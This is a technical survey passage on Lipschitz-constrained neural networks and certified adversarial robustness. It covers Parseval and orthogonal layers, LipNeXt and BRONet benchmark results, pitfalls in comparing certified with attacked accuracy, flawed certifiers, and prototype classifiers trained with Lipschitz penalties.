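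Strictly, a function is a contraction if some constant L below 1 satisfies the inequality for every pair of inputs. If L is exactly 1, the function may preserve distances but never increases them. The contractive autoencoder and the Deep Contractive Network need not be contractions in this sense, because they only penalise derivatives at training points. A contraction is also not necessarily robust to attacks. Halving the toy classifier's logits makes it a contraction with L = 0.71, but the margin also halves, so the certified radius is still 1.5.

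### A guarantee for one neighbourhood

A robust classifier might be nearly flat around each image and change abruptly between classes. These abrupt changes would make its Lipschitz constant over all inputs large, even if they were far from any image. Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee, introduced earlier, avoids this problem by using only the largest ‖J_c − J_k‖ within a radius R of the image.

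The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The change in the gap is the integral of (J_c − J_k) · δ along that line. If the whole line lies within the ball, the integral is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest ‖J_c − J_k‖ in the ball. To close the gap, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation whose norm is at least the gap divided by that maximum, or one that leaves the ball.

The guarantee and the cross-Lipschitz penalty both involve the differences between rows of the Jacobian. The guarantee requires a bound on these differences throughout the ball around the input, but the penalty measures them only at the training points. Hein and Andriushchenko derive such a bound for networks with one hidden layer, and warn that the computation grows rapidly with depth.

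Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) tested their local Lipschitz guarantee and cross-Lipschitz penalty on networks with 1,024 hidden units. Guarantees based on a global Lipschitz constant were, on average, 13% to 69% as large as the local ones, depending on the dataset and the regulariser. On MNIST, the penalty increased the guaranteed distance with similar or better clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it didn't clearly improve the guarantees. They also trained a 32-layer residual network with the penalty. Their attack on it needed perturbations two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but they had no way to compute a guarantee for a network that deep.

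### Why multiplying layer norms gives a loose limit

The usual way to bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU's is 1. The product is always a valid upper bound, but the network reaches it only if every layer stretches the signal as much as it can and outputs it in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

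Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show how badly this can fail. Let

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product of the constants is a million, but the true constant is zero, because y is never negative and z is therefore always zero. In published measurements, the product exceeded tighter limits by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

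The limit is loose partly because it depends on how scale is divided between the layers. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the product a lot. For a three-layer MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues reduced the limit from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds just by choosing better scales. A more elaborate method reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

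They also argue that training can make the product useful. Their networks replace each hidden value u with the pair cos u and sin u. The pair's derivative with respect to u always has length 1, so every unit keeps responding to changes in u. For most of the limits they tested, these networks reached lower cross-entropy than several rival designs.

### Building the limit into the network

Instead of calculating a limit after training, designers can control each layer's constant during training. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep each hidden layer's weight matrix close to having perpendicular rows of length 1. After every ordinary weight update, they apply

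W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. The update turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. Cisse and colleagues take only one step per weight update to save time, so the constraint holds only approximately.

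Parseval networks also had to change the shortcut connections in residual networks. A shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so even if the block's own Lipschitz constant is 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. Twenty such blocks in a row would allow a factor of about a million. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1. Cisse and colleagues reported state-of-the-art clean accuracy and better resistance to attacks. But they used only ordinary weight decay on the last layer, so the design doesn't fix the whole network's constant in advance.

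Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which caps the largest singular value at about 1 but lets the smaller ones shrink. If ten layers each halve the direction that separates two classes, the margin shrinks by a factor of 1,024 while the limit on L stays at 1, so the certified radius shrinks with the margin. Small singular values also weaken the gradients used in training. For this reason, *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1.

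An orthogonal matrix has singular values of exactly 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. One way to produce such a matrix is to take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions this always gives a rotation, so training only has to choose the angle. Hu and colleagues save computation by moving the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation to the exponential and an exact correction after every epoch.

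The activation function should also preserve distances as far as possible. ReLU maps both −1 and −3 to zero, which erases the difference between them. GroupSort sorts small groups of values, so it only changes their order. Hu and colleagues take the absolute value of some channels and leave the others unchanged. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant, even when they use ReLU.

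Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their network therefore uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions and orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

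A limit on L is useful only if the margins are also large. In Prach and Lampert's experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network had 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy. A common remedy is to subtract √2 L ε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so that the original logit has to exceed the others by at least that much. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the amount subtracted is about 0.2.

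### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks have the highest certified accuracies among the deterministic Lipschitz networks in their comparison. The closest competitor is BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). The tables give accuracy in percent under L2 budgets, starting with CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
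| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget. LiResNet is an older design.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
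| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Much of the recent progress is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is 5.5 points ahead of BRONet on clean images but only 1.3 points ahead at a perturbation budget of 108/255, and it has more than seven times as many weights. Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's ImageNet lead at 36/255 as 3%, but that compares networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is half a point behind LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the weights. LipNeXt's improvement at a budget of 1 is much larger.

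### Why certified and attacked accuracy don't compare

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7%. These figures don't show that LipNeXt is more robust, because they are for different perturbation budgets. RobustBench's figure is for an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. LipNeXt's is for an L2 budget of 0.14, and that certificate guarantees resistance to L∞ changes only up to 0.65/255, less than one step on the 256-level scale of a digital image.

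Even at the same budget, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are not directly comparable. The first is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whereas the second is a lower bound, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose 60% of the test images have a certificate, 25% are misclassified under attack, and the remaining 15% resist the attack but have no certificate. True robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 75%. Another network with 70% accuracy under attack could be more or less robust than this one. Running the same strong attack on both networks would give a fairer comparison.

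A certificate also depends on correct software. Certifiers often estimate spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping the method early makes the Lipschitz bound L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in one well-known implementation, which certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58 although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

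Rounding errors are another risk, since the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers and found none for test images at the usual perturbation sizes. But someone who controls the weights can create them. Murray added a bias of a million to each unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the huge intermediate values magnify the rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, the same trick made at least 7.9% of the certificates false. Murray's certifier includes a bound on the rounding error and rejects all of these false certificates.

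### What a guarantee costs

A Jacobian penalty takes little compute and works with any differentiable network, but it does not guarantee robustness on any individual image. LipNeXt can certify an image with one forward pass, but only against small perturbations, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet is more than 20 points below that of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised transformer.

The constraint also limited which components LipNeXt could use. Standard attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, multiplies functions of the input together and has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

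### Prototype classifiers with Lipschitz training

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) try to combine a penalty that takes little compute with a classifier that has its own robustness certificate. A prototype classifier stores example images and gives each input the class of the nearest one. Suppose an input is at distance 1 from the nearest prototype of the right class and 3 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by r changes each distance by at most r, so the class can't change while r is less than 1.

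Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so Khan and colleagues measure distances between features that a neural network computes. The certificate then applies to changes in the features. If the network has Lipschitz constant L around the image, a radius of ε in the features guarantees a radius of ε/L in the image. In the example, L = 2 would give a radius of 0.5 in the image.

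To keep L small, they add random noise to each training image x to get a second image y, and add this penalty to the loss:

λ × max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where φ(x) is the list of features and the target L is 0.032. The term L²‖x − y‖² doesn't depend on the weights, so for any pair that exceeds the limit, the penalty's gradient is the same as it would be with L = 0. For small noise, that is a random estimate of a Jacobian penalty on the features. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit at the end of training, so the method is close to a Jacobian penalty there, though its noise isn't very small.

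A larger λ enforces the limit more strictly but reduces clean accuracy, as the next table shows. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| λ | MNIST: pairs over the limit | Clean | CIFAR-10: pairs over the limit | Clean | Imagenette: pairs over the limit | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98.5% | 100% | 78.1% | 98% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 98.3% | 95% | 75.5% | 55% | 66.5% |
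| 100 | 4% | 98.1% | 40% | 67.0% | 13% | 30.7% |

Even if no pairs exceeded the limit, this would not certify robustness, because random noise rarely points in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. If a network maps 784 pixels linearly to 16 features, the number used in the MNIST experiment, its largest stretch is at least √(784/16) = 7 times its root-mean-square stretch in random directions. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness as empirical, not certified.

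The measured gains are large on MNIST. With λ = 10, the prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.2, while every network trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the penalty raised the average L2 perturbation needed to fool the prototype classifier from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, this average was 0.194 with or without the penalty, although the penalty helped against PGD. Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of classifier mattered more than the penalty.

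They used only one random start per attack and didn't run AutoAttack, so stronger attacks might lower these figures. They also warn against leaving the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximises. They did this by mistake in their early experiments, which weakened the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were.
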